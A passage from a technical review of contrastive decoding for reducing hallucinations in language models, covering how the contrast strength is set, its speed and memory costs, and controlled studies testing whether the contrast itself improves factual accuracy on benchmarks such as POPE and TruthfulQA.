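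Dividing the second run's logits by a temperature T has the same effect on the ranking of tokens as dividing γ by T, so the temperature test is roughly a test of λ. The match is not exact because the test used beam search, which compares partial translations, so constants that cancel within one step can matter. The table shows results for the smaller of the two models tested. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, where higher is better.

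| Second run's temperature | Equivalent λ | COMET, sentences the model had hallucinated | COMET, other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second run | 0 | 47.4 | 77.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 61.4 | 75.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 62.0 | 74.3 |
| 0.5 | unlimited | 58.5 | 71.9 |

Hallucinated sentences improve a great deal at any of these strengths, while the other sentences get steadily worse as the contrast grows.

Training constants can matter as much as λ. Guo and colleagues tried four values of the constant a in DHI's loss. MC1 on TruthfulQA was 39.5 at a = 0, 41.2 at 0.01, 41.9 at 0.05 and 40.2 at 0.2. They list 40.5 for induce-then-contrast decoding, so DHI scores higher at only two of the four values. They don't report choosing a on separate questions, so 41.9 is the best of four scores on the test itself.

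### Different settings for different tests

For TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues used the bare ratio without a plausibility constraint (α = 0, β = 1). For FActScore, they used λ = 1 with the usual constraint (α = 0.1, β = 2). Guo and colleagues list the same two pairs of α and β values for DHI.

The first pair works only in the multiple-choice test, which requires a score for every token in every supplied answer. With α = 0.1, one token below the threshold would give a whole answer zero probability, and answers written by people often contain a word to which the model assigns low probability. Setting α = 0 avoids this, but in free writing it would allow tokens such as "Banana" in the Derrick Rose example. The TruthfulQA scores therefore come from a configuration that is unsuitable for generating text.

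Zhang and colleagues took the TruthfulQA settings from DoLa and chose the FActScore settings after preliminary experiments on that benchmark. They ran DoLa and the large-minus-small method with the same settings and report no separate tuning for either. This may have disadvantaged both methods. DoLa, for example, scored 61.3 on FActScore, below the unmodified model's 63.8.

The value β = 2 also doesn't fit DHI's own formula, which subtracts β times the hallucination-prone model's logits and limits β to between 0 and 1. Suppose the two models agree about every token. With β = 2 the score would be log p − 2 log p = −log p, so the least likely token to pass the constraint would win. The 2 makes sense only in Zhang and colleagues' notation, where β multiplies the base model's score. (*HICD* (2025), which contrasts a model with a version induced to hallucinate, uses the standard form, so its α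 is λ.)

The listed α = 0 also conflicts with DHI's results. At α = 0 the plausibility constraint should keep every token, so removing it should change nothing, but removing it lowered the average of MC1, MC2 and MC3 from 53.2 to 51.7. Either the experiment used another value, or the code follows the printed equation, which at α = 0 discards every token with a negative logit.

### A replication on eight models

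The best evidence on sensitivity to λ comes from context-aware decoding, which subtracts the output of a run without the source document. Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, retested the method on eight models with 3 to 11 billion weights. Two of the four datasets consist of news articles. The other two, Debatepedia and PubMedQA, call for summaries that answer a question about a debate or a biomedical text. Each table cell gives FactKB (factual consistency) followed by ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference), averaged over the eight models.

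| λ | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Debatepedia | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.2 / 29.1 | 50.1 / 25.2 | 32.7 / 15.5 | 89.1 / 29.1 |
| 0.15 | 87.2 / 30.4 | 55.7 / 25.4 | 35.1 / 14.9 | 90.6 / 28.7 |
| 0.3 | 88.4 / 30.7 | 58.0 / 25.3 | 38.1 / 14.7 | 91.7 / 28.4 |
| 0.5 | 87.7 / 30.7 | 58.1 / 24.8 | 38.7 / 14.5 | 93.3 / 27.9 |

Factual consistency improved at every strength tested, and the scores changed gradually, so an approximate value of λ is good enough here. The best value depends on the dataset and on what the user wants. On the two question-based datasets, every increase in λ raised FactKB and lowered ROUGE-1. Xu suggests that the reference summaries in these datasets use more of their own wording, so a generated summary that stays close to the source overlaps less with them. Xu prefers λ = 0.3 for news, while Shi and colleagues recommended 0.5 for summarisation.

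The averages include some losses. At λ = 0.3, FactKB scores fell slightly for both FLAN-T5 models on CNN/DailyMail and PubMedQA, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct on Debatepedia. The study measured faithfulness at strengths up to 0.5, and its results don't establish how sensitive a trained hallucinating copy is at λ = 1 or above.

### Setting the strength by confidence

A single λ treats easy and difficult tokens alike. Waldendorf and colleagues therefore tested a rule that weakens the contrast when the model is confident. If m is the probability of the base model's top token,

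γ = 1 − m^β, which is equivalent to λ = m^(−β) − 1

With β = 0.2, a top probability of 0.95 gives λ = 0.01, and one of 0.1 gives λ = 0.58. The next table compares this rule with a fixed λ of 1. The hallucination counts come from an automatic detector and cover 21 language pairs. The COMET averages leave out translation between English and Pashto, which produced about half of the hallucinations.

| Model and measure | No contrast | Fixed strength | Automatic strength |
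|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million weights: COMET, hallucinated sentences | 47.4 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| 418 million weights: COMET, other sentences | 77.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 |
| 418 million weights: hallucinations detected | 2,868 | 1,429 | 1,962 |
| 1.2 billion weights: COMET, hallucinated sentences | 54.4 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| 1.2 billion weights: COMET, other sentences | 80.8 | 78.2 | 80.6 |
| 1.2 billion weights: hallucinations detected | 2,052 | 839 | 1,483 |

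The automatic rule prevents most of the damage to good translations, but it repairs fewer bad ones. This is probably because models can hallucinate confidently, and the rule applies almost no correction when they do. Waldendorf and colleagues recommend using the fixed strength, but only after a separate detector has flagged a hallucination.

Their rule also replaces one constant with another. They tried three values of β on Hausa-to-English translation, and the best value ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 depending on how they had damaged the second run. The version in the table has no α, but it always applies the contrast to 25 candidate tokens. The attention scaling of 0.01 is another constant. A different version uses the automatic weight together with α, so both need tuning.

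### Setting the strength by divergence

AdaCAD, a variant of context-aware decoding, sets λ at each token to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs:

λ = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m), where m is now the average of p and q

D is the KL divergence. With base-2 logarithms, λ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. The contrast is meant to be strong when a document contradicts the model's memory, because such a document changes the distribution a lot, and weak when the document agrees with it.

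The rule would help with the film question from the previous section, where context-aware decoding with λ = 1 replaced the correct "Rashida Jones" with "Zooey Rice". With the invented probabilities used there, "Zooey" overtakes "Rashida" only when λ is above 0.44. The divergence is at most 0.32 no matter how the remaining probability is distributed, so "Rashida" stays ahead.

The same rule would fail on the Derrick Rose question. The base model and its hallucinating copy both put most of their probability on "Two" and "One", so their divergence is only 0.06, but correcting the answer takes a λ of about 0.13. A trained copy is meant to resemble the base model, so the divergence stays low even when the copy helps identify the error. The rule therefore seems better suited to conflicts with a document than to induce-then-contrast decoding.

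DeCoRe sets λ to the entropy of the base model's distribution, so λ doesn't depend on the second run. The table shows the three rules applied to the Derrick Rose probabilities.

| Rule | λ | Greedy answer | Constants that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, β = 0.2 | 0.16 | One (true) | β, number of candidates, damage to the second run |
| Confidence, β = 0.7 | 0.67 | One (true) | the same |
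| Divergence (AdaCAD) | 0.06 | Two | scale of the divergence |
| Entropy (DeCoRe) | 0.98 | One (true) | scale of the entropy, which heads to switch off |

For the same token, the largest λ is about 16 times the smallest. All three rules react to uncertainty or disagreement, but none of them determines how much correction is right.

### Setting the strength across experts inside one model

Fang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?*, developed an automatic rule for mixture-of-experts models. The layers of such a model contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. At each token the method works as follows:

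1. It groups the final layer's experts by how similar their predictions are.
2. It rates each group by its confidence and by its share of the experts, and treats the top group as reliable.
3. It hides the words in the prompt that receive the most attention and runs the other groups again, so that they make more errors.
4. It averages the other groups' logits, giving more weight to groups that diverge more from the reliable one, and subtracts the result from the reliable group's logits.
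5. It mixes this difference into the model's original logits:

final score = (1 − w) × original + w × difference

The weight w is the entropy of the model's original prediction divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when all tokens are equally likely. Fang and colleagues call it λ, but this is not the λ in the standard formula. In one example, the correction changed the model's answer to which state produces the most peaches from Georgia to California, the correct answer.

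Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size makes w depend on that size. In the Derrick Rose example, the base model's entropy is 0.98. With the example's four tokens, w is 0.71, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 it is only 0.08, even though the model is equally unsure between "One" and "Two" in both cases.

Other settings also have to be chosen, including the number of groups and the attention threshold above which the method hides a word. Fang and colleagues chose this threshold through validation experiments. By their definition, a higher threshold hides fewer words, but they also write that a threshold set too high hides too many, so anyone adjusting it should check the direction first.

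On FACTOR's Wikipedia questions, the method raised accuracy from 55.2 to 58.5 per cent for Qwen-MoE and from 29.8 to 55.4 per cent for LLaMA-MoE. The ablations remove parts of the grouping and the word-hiding step, but none replaces the automatic weight w with a fixed one, so they don't test whether setting w automatically contributed to the gains.

### Switching the contrast on only when needed

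In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a fixed contrast strength but apply it only at tokens where the model's confidence is low compared with its confidence at recent tokens. The second run uses the same text with the high-confidence words replaced by a meaningless placeholder. This improved accuracy on competition mathematics by roughly 3 to 5 per cent for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights. They did not test hallucination.

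This method has more settings than ordinary contrastive decoding. Besides λ, the user has to choose how many top tokens to include in the confidence measure, how many recent tokens to compare with, which shares count as low and high confidence, and which placeholder to use.

### Can the settings disappear?

All of these methods have settings. When a formula has no strength parameter, it is usually because its designers fixed a constant at 1. Li and colleagues' original score, log p − log q, has no λ because it weights both models equally, and O'Brien and Lewis got better results by changing that weight. AdaCAD sets λ to the divergence multiplied by 1. Multiplying by 3 would be just as automatic and would correct the Derrick Rose answer by raising λ from 0.06 to 0.18.

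A derivation can justify λ = 1, but only under its own assumptions. λ is the inverse of the penalty for leaving the base model, so setting the penalty to 1 gives λ = 1 but doesn't explain why the penalty should be 1. The argument is stronger when a small model and its fine-tuned version are used to steer a larger model. In that case, λ = 1 gives the optimal distribution if the log-ratio of the small pair is exactly the right reward for the large model and the penalty is the same. There is little reason to expect the log-ratio to be the right reward for factual accuracy, because the small model can favour false answers. A derivation would remove the need to tune λ only if it proved that its value gives the most accurate text, and none of these rules comes with such a proof.

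### Time per token

Contrastive decoding needs two runs per token, but the delay depends on the second model and the hardware.

| Source | Second run | Time compared with ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B model with an adapter | about 1.6 times |
| Xu | the same model without the document | 1.8 times |
| Liu and colleagues | 1B model, with an 8B base model | 1.3 times |

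Zhang and colleagues also write in the same paper that their method doesn't reduce speed, because the two models can run simultaneously. That is possible if the hardware has room for both, but the computation still roughly doubles.

Xu measured 0.077 seconds per token, up from 0.042, when running the two passes one after the other on a single graphics card. Processing them together would save time but use more memory. By Xu's count, for a document of c tokens, a question of x tokens and a summary of y tokens, ordinary decoding processes c + x + y tokens and context-aware decoding processes c + 2x + 2y, because only one run reads the document. With c = 1,000, x = 20 and y = 100, the total rises from 1,120 tokens to 1,240, an increase of 11 per cent. The delay increases much more because a model can read the whole document in parallel but has to write the summary one token at a time. A trained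 copy also has to read the document, so its total would be 2,240 tokens.

A small second model saves less time than its size suggests. In their 2026 work on decoupled contrastive decoding, Liu and colleagues found that a 1-billion-weight Llama model took 3.8 milliseconds per run, more than half the 7.0 milliseconds taken by an 8-billion-weight one.

Fang and colleagues' method for mixture-of-experts models is slower, but the slowdown is hard to compare with that of other methods because they give no time for ordinary decoding. They report that generating 100 tokens takes 21 seconds with LLaMA-MoE and 76 seconds with Qwen-MoE, which is 10 and 26 per cent longer than with another contrastive method.

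### Memory

Zhang and colleagues call the extra memory negligible because they train the copy with low-rank adapters. An adapter of rank 8 on three matrices in each of 32 layers has about 6.3 million parameters, or 13 megabytes at two bytes each. But this saves memory only if the adapter is applied to the model being steered. They applied theirs to the pretrained Llama-2-7B instead of the chat model, so the program has to load both sets of weights, and the second set takes about 14 gigabytes.

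Each run also needs its own cache, where the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Adapters don't reduce the memory this takes, which for Llama-2-7B at two bytes per number is about half a megabyte per token, or 2 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens.

Applying the contrast selectively doesn't remove the second cache either. Tang and colleagues describe their memory overhead as minimal, but their second cache is as large as the first. The program must also update it by running every token or placeholder through the model, even where it applies no contrast. Postponing these updates and processing several tokens together would save time but not memory.

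### Drafting tokens ahead

Liu and colleagues reduce the delay by adapting speculative decoding, in which a fast model guesses several tokens and the slower models check them together. One round has four steps:

1. A small draft model, trained to imitate the base model, proposes five tokens.
2. The base model and the second model each score all five in one run.
3. The program accepts each token in turn with probability min(1, c/d), where c is its probability under contrastive decoding and d its probability under the draft model.
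4. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which c is greater than d, in proportion to c − d. If it accepts all five, it draws one more token from the contrastive distribution.

Step 4 exactly corrects for the draft model's errors, so the output follows the same distribution as ordinary contrastive decoding. Drafting therefore changes speed but not factual accuracy.

On MMLU with Llama models of 8 and 1 billion weights, the program accepted an average of 1.44 drafted tokens per round and added one of its own. A round takes 15.5 milliseconds in total: 5 × 0.63 for drafting, 7.98 for the base model and 4.38 for the second model. That is 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.8 without drafting, which gives an estimated speed-up of 1.70 times. The measured speed-up was 1.50 times.

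Earlier methods used the second model itself to draft. In the same test, the program accepted more of that model's guesses, 2.45 per round, but each guess took 3.5 milliseconds, and the speed-up was only 1.34 times.

Across four tasks (programming, mathematics, MMLU and news summaries) and three model pairs with an 8-billion-parameter base, the average speed-up over ordinary contrastive decoding was 1.65 to 1.95 times. The pair most like induce-then-contrast decoding subtracts the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B from its instruction-tuned version, and it ran 1.77 times faster at λ = 0.1 and 1.72 times faster at λ = 0.5. A stronger contrast tends to reduce the speed-up because the target moves away from the base model that the draft model imitates. None of the tasks measured hallucination, and the experiments left out the plausibility constraint, although the method allows for it.

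Drafting also speeds up ordinary decoding, so the contrast still makes decoding slower by comparison. The next table gives speeds relative to contrastive decoding without drafting. Liu and colleagues set λ = 0 for this comparison, so both models run but the output is the base model's.

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Base model alone | 1.27 | 1.31 |
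| Contrastive decoding with drafting | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| Base model alone with drafting | 2.55 | 1.88 |

Contrastive decoding with drafting is faster than the base model alone without drafting. But adding the contrast to a service that already uses drafting would still slow it down by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

### Closed models

Outside users cannot apply any of these methods to a model if the company that runs it hides its scores. Zhang and colleagues leave such models to future work. Methods that remove layers, switch off attention heads or regroup experts need even more access, because they change how the model runs internally.

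A fixed λ with the plausibility constraint still works when a service returns log-probabilities for only a few top tokens. So does a λ calculated from the top token's probability, as in Waldendorf and colleagues' rule. The entropy and divergence rules need the full distribution, so a short list would give only an approximation. The user would also have to request each token separately, because the contrast has to choose each token before the model can continue. Drafting would avoid some of these requests, but only if the service also returned scores for user-supplied text.

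## Tests of whether the contrast itself reduces hallucination

Contrastive decoding changes several things at once, so a higher score doesn't prove that the subtraction removed hallucinations. The plausibility constraint makes sampling less random, and the subtraction can push all answers in one direction or make the model more cautious. Researchers can test for these effects by replacing the contrast with something that carries no information about hallucinations, such as random noise or a constant, and checking whether the score still improves. The most thorough tests use vision-language models, because it is easy to check whether an object is in a picture.

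### Controlling for less random decoding

Many contrastive methods for images have shown gains over ordinary sampling, but the plausibility constraint improves sampling even without a contrast. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* gives the example of a question about a mobile phone that isn't in the picture. The vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5-7B gives "No" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "Yes" 8.8 per cent, so sampling produces the wrong answer about once in 11 tries. With α = 0.1, the constraint removes every token with a probability below 9.12 per cent, including "Yes", so the model always answers this question correctly.

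The paper's control used the constraint without the contrast. It covered three models and POPE's three ways of choosing absent objects, with images from the GQA dataset. Averaged over the nine combinations, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores for a noisy image and also uses the constraint, raised it by 2.0. The paper concludes that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gain, but by these averages it accounts for about 70 per cent.

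Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, ran the same control on image descriptions and included two newer models. They also tested self-introspective decoding, whose second run keeps only the least informative parts of the image. The table gives the share of 500 captions with at least one invented object. The three middle rows use α = 0.1.

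| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint only, no contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest share on every model, but the contrastive methods sampled their tokens, so the difference may not come from the contrast. The fourth row isolates the contrast's effect. Adding a contrast to the constraint made the captions worse in five of six cases, all except self-introspective decoding on LLaVA. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* also tested captions with greedy decoding throughout, and visual contrastive decoding raised the share from 21.6 to 25.4 per cent.

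The constraint makes sampling nearly the same as greedy decoding for yes-or-no questions but less so for longer text, although both papers describe it as turning sampling into greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues measured the overlap between the distinct tokens in LLaVA's sampled and greedy answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.34 without the constraint, 0.41 at the usual α = 0.1 and 0.97 at α = 1. At the usual setting, the constraint probably helps captions mainly by removing unlikely tokens.

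### Replacing the contrast with a constant

Visual contrastive decoding assumes that a model hallucinates more when it sees a noisy image, so on POPE, noise should make it say yes to absent objects more often. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* found that noise instead lowered LLaVA-v1.5-7B's share of yes answers from 39.2 per cent to 28.2 per cent on COCO photographs with randomly chosen absent objects. Subtracting the noisy run therefore pushes the answers towards yes.

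The paper compared this with two deliberately crude ways of getting more yes answers, neither of which can detect a hallucination. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close.

The published accuracy and share of yes answers also reveal how many objects the model invented. Half of POPE's questions name an object that is present, so in percentages of all questions

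invented objects = (share of yes answers + 50 − accuracy) / 2

The remaining errors are objects that the model missed. The table applies this to LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding on COCO photographs.

| Method | Accuracy, random objects | Invented | Missed | Accuracy, adversarial objects | Invented | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.1 | 1.1 | 11.9 | 83.6 | 4.5 | 11.9 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 81.9 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
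| Added prompt | 87.6 | 1.3 | 11.1 | 83.7 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| Close calls become "Yes" | 89.6 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 8.3 | 8.2 |

In the random setting, visual contrastive decoding raised the share of questions on which the model invented an object from 1.1 to 3.9 per cent. Accuracy still rose, because the model missed fewer real objects. In the adversarial setting, where the model was already inventing more objects, the same shift lowered accuracy. The rule for close calls did better in both settings. POPE accuracy can therefore rise even when the method increases the error it is meant to reduce.

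Bendre and colleagues examined how far contrastive decoding shifts the answer to each of 9,000 POPE questions. With λ = 1, it adds a single number to the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No". A method that corrects hallucinations should lower this difference more when a yes answer is wrong than when it is right. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated "Yes" is pushed further towards "No" than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 means the shift is unrelated to hallucination.

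They then replaced the contrast with a constant, adding the same number for every question. In the table, "average as constant" uses each method's own average shift as that number. The last column again comes from the formula above.

| Method | AUC | Average shift, hallucinated "Yes" | Average shift, correct "Yes" | Accuracy | Accuracy, average as constant | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
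| Greedy decoding | – | – | – | 85.5 | – | 2.9 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 0.52 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 6.6 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 0.64 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 2.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 0.69 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 4.2 |

Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5 per cent of the hallucinated yes answers further towards "Yes". In those cases the model was more likely to report the absent object when given the clear image than when given the noisy one. Instruction contrastive decoding, which uses a misleading instruction for the second run, moved hallucinated answers in the right direction, but by only 0.17 on average. The median distance from the point where an answer changes was 3.16.

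Using the average shift for every question, instead of each question's own shift, improved accuracy for two of the three methods and barely changed it for instruction contrastive decoding. The best constant, 0.84 to 0.86, reached 86.9 per cent, higher than any contrastive method. Bendre and colleagues picked that constant using the test questions, but the advantage this gave it is probably negligible because they fitted only one number to 9,000 questions. The average-shift comparison doesn't have this advantage.

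An insensitive test could also produce AUC values near 0.5. To rule this out, Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether the object was present, and built an artificial shift from the classifier's predictions. That shift reached an AUC of about 0.89, so the internal states contain information that could separate the two groups. The damaged runs contain much of it too, which may explain why it largely cancels in the subtraction.

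The paper's conclusion that the correction is unrelated to hallucination is well supported for visual contrastive decoding but too strong for self-introspective decoding, where the AUC of 0.69 is clearly above chance. Bendre and colleagues discount this result because hallucination explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in the shift. That figure is low partly because only 7 per cent of the yes answers were hallucinated. If the shifts follow a bell curve and the AUC stayed the same, hallucination would explain about 11 per cent of the variation in a sample with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. The method carries some information about hallucination, but too little to do better than a constant on this test.

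### Replacing the contrast with random noise

For captions, Bendre and colleagues used random noise as the control. A constant would not work, because adding the same number to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They recorded the adjustments each method made to the ten leading candidates at every step, then added random numbers with the same mean and spread. They kept the plausibility constraint in place.

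On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 57.2 per cent of captions contained an invented object with visual contrastive decoding, compared with 51.4 per cent when matched noise replaced the contrast. With self-introspective decoding, the rate was 51.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for its matched noise. Each figure is an average over three runs. With 500 captions, one run has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two rates for self-introspective decoding are practically equal.

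The real contrast did no better than random noise. The noise was small and averaged close to zero, so this control is nearly the same as using the constraint alone, which gave 53.4 per cent. The result therefore does not show that noise reduces hallucination.

Bendre and colleagues also counted how often the contrast raised or lowered the logits of real and invented objects. Among the object words that appeared in captions, every method raised invented objects more often than it lowered them. This count is biased because a raised token is more likely to appear in the caption. Their count over the ten leading candidates avoids this bias. In that count, the contrast moved most real and most invented objects in the same direction in seven of nine combinations of model and method.

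A better test than that count is how much one token's logit rises relative to another's. Self-introspective decoding favoured real objects on all three models, with an average adjustment 0.34 to 0.70 higher for real objects than for invented ones. For the other two methods, the gap was never above 0.05 and was sometimes slightly negative. On the two newer models, however, the constraint alone produced better captions than self-introspective decoding did.

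### Replies to the image studies

Defenders of contrastive decoding can answer that these studies tested poor second runs. *Beyond Blind Noising* agrees that visual contrastive decoding rests on a false assumption. It argues that noise destroys useful visual information as well as triggering hallucinations, so the subtraction removes real content along with invented content. To fix this, it uses a second kind of vision model, trained on images without paired text. Noise affects the visual information this model receives but doesn't trigger hallucinations in it, so comparing how the two kinds of model react to the same noise is meant to isolate the part of the noise's effect that causes hallucination.

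The paper reports about five times the error reduction of visual contrastive decoding. Visual contrastive decoding is a weak baseline if it does no better than greedy decoding, as the studies above found on most tests. A comparison with greedy decoding and with the best constant would be more convincing.

The other reply is that neither study tested a model trained to hallucinate. The one-way shift came from a damaged run that answered "No" too often, whereas a copy trained on invented objects would probably answer "Yes" too often. Subtracting that copy would then push answers towards "No" and reduce invented objects. But a constant could do that as well, so the copy would still have to do better than one. The trained copy that Lyu and colleagues used reduced invented objects without shortening the captions, which a general bias towards saying less can't explain.

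### A controlled test on text

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested 15 methods on instruction-tuned text models. These models start with higher TruthfulQA scores than the models used in most earlier work, so they have less room to improve. Sun compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding on 100 TruthfulQA questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate free-form answers and Llama-3.3-70B to judge them. Greedy decoding gave answers that were both truthful and informative on 59 per cent of questions, contrastive decoding on 57 per cent, and sampling at a temperature of 0.3 on 61 per cent.

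The two-point difference amounts to two answers, well within the uncertainty. If the two methods got different marks on a fifth of the questions, as happened with another method in the study, the 95 per cent interval is about plus or minus 9 points. The test therefore doesn't show whether contrastive decoding slightly helped or slightly hurt the combined score.

The separate scores changed much more. Truthfulness rose from 66 to 93 per cent and informativeness fell from 69 to 61 per cent. These figures and the combined score together determine how many answers fell into each category.

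| Answer | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative | 59 | 57 |
| Truthful but uninformative | 7 | 36 |
| False but informative | 10 | 4 |
| False and uninformative | 24 | 3 |

Contrastive decoding cut false answers from 34 to 7, but nearly all the improvement came from truthful answers that tell the user little, and the number of useful true answers didn't increase. Sun interprets this as added caution rather than better factual accuracy. Users who prefer no answer to a false one might still prefer the contrastive version.

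A stronger contrast made the answers more cautious. In a test with 50 questions per setting, raising the weight from 0.1 to 2.0 lowered informativeness from 76 to 42 per cent and the combined score from 66 to 40 per cent. The 66 per cent at the weakest setting isn't evidence of a gain over greedy decoding, which scored 59 per cent in the main test, because the two tests used different numbers of questions.

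Sun describes contrastive decoding as subtracting a weaker model's logits but never names the weaker model. It could have been either the pretrained Llama-3-8B or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, both of which also appear in the study. The choice matters because subtracting a pretrained model from a chat model amplifies the habits learned in chat training, including caution, along with any gain in truthfulness. Without knowing which model was subtracted, nobody can repeat the test exactly or determine what it implies about induce-then-contrast decoding.

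Another caveat is that Sun reimplemented the earlier methods, and the official DoLa code doesn't support Llama 3. DoLa scored 1 to 3 points below greedy decoding in all seven layer settings tested. Gema and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also got weak DoLa results with Llama 3 models on TruthfulQA's MC1, but an error in the reimplementation could also have contributed to Sun's low scores.

Asking the model to reason step by step was a much stronger alternative. It raised the combined score from 61 to 73 per cent on 200 questions and took about 1.5 times as long as greedy decoding, similar to contrastive decoding. A version limited to short answers scored 75 per cent, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

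### How much the judge matters

Sun had several models judge the same stored answers to all 817 questions. The answers came from greedy decoding, a trained adapter that adjusts the logits, and self-critique, in which the model revises its first answer. The table shows the combined score for greedy decoding and how many points higher or lower each other method scored.

| Judge | Greedy decoding | Adapter | Self-critique |
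|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, original marks | 61.1 | −2.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, run again | 63.2 | +1.0 | – |
| Qwen-235B | 50.6 | −1.5 | +2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | −2.3 | −3.9 |

Scores for identical greedy answers vary by more than 20 points between judges. Self-critique appears to help with two judges and hurt with the third. The adapter's result reversed on a second run with the same judge, although none of the adapter's differences is statistically significant.

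Answer length explains much of the judges' disagreement over self-critique. On the 408 revisions longer than the first answer, the original marks show a gain of 7.1 points and GPT-6 Astra's a loss of 7.4. On the 382 shorter revisions, no judge's marks show a clear difference. A strict judge may mark an answer false if it contains any false claim, and a longer answer has more chances to include one. There are no human labels to settle which judge is right.

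Sun didn't have other judges mark the contrastive answers, so these reversals don't directly undermine the scores of 59 and 57 per cent. They do suggest caution about small differences in free-form TruthfulQA scores, especially for a method that changes how long or how cautious the answers are. The same greedy answers also scored 76, 80 or 83 per cent depending on which of three versions of the instructions the judge was given.

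### What MC2 measures when scores are differences

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA needs no judge, but contrastive decoding changes what its scores mean. Its MC2 score normally compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false reference answers. Zhang and colleagues used only the ratio of the two models' probabilities for this test, so an answer with almost no probability under either model can count as much as one that is likely under both.

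Suppose a question has two true and two false reference answers, with the invented probabilities below, and the second model is an exact copy of the first.

| Reference answer | Base model | Identical second model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, first wording | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| True, second wording | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| False, first wording | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 1 |
| False, second wording | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

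The base model's MC2 is 0.0011/0.0112, or 0.10. With the ratio it becomes 2/4, or 0.50. The identical copy adds no information, so the increase comes only from removing the base model's strong preference for a false answer. In general, a ratio that is nearly the same for every answer moves MC2 towards the share of reference answers that are true. The standard formula with λ = 1 doesn't have this problem, because subtracting an identical model leaves every score unchanged.

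The ratio also removes most of the usual penalty for length. A long answer has a low probability because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. This happens under both models, so dividing one probability by the other largely cancels the effect. Long true answers can then contribute more to MC2, even if the model would rarely write them.

MC1 is a useful check because flattening the scores doesn't by itself put the best true answer first. In Zhang and colleagues' test of DoLa on Llama-2-7B-Chat, MC2 rose from 54.6 to 60.8 while MC1 fell from 37.6 to 33.0, so the MC2 gain alone would have been misleading. With their own trained copy, both measures rose substantially. Flattening can't easily explain that, so the copy's scores must help separate true reference answers from false ones. Those scores could reflect either false content or the style of the answers.

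### Known flaws in TruthfulQA

The style explanation is plausible because true and false answers in TruthfulQA differ in wording. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and number of negations. Without access to the questions, it identified true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing the count of negations lowered this to 62.5 per cent, the largest drop for any single feature. Negation is often appropriate because the questions concern misconceptions, but a method could also score higher merely by making a model more likely to deny things.

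HaluEval, the source of the false answers used to train most hallucinating copies, has a worse version of this flaw. Its false answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its correct ones, and the same six features separate them with an AUC of 0.97. A copy trained on the false answers could therefore learn to write long, confident statements without learning much about which facts are wrong. Subtracting it would penalise that style, which could raise the score on TruthfulQA, where the true answer is often a denial. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the benchmark scores don't rule it out.

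The classifier's result applies to a revised version of TruthfulQA. In the original multiple-choice version, several false answers often paraphrase each other, so a model that sees all the options can do well by choosing the odd one out. To fix this, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, replaced the options with one true and one false answer, similar in format and length where possible. Models' scores on the two versions were highly correlated, and nearly all models scored higher on the new one. Evans and colleagues therefore think earlier results are probably valid, but they recommend the new version.

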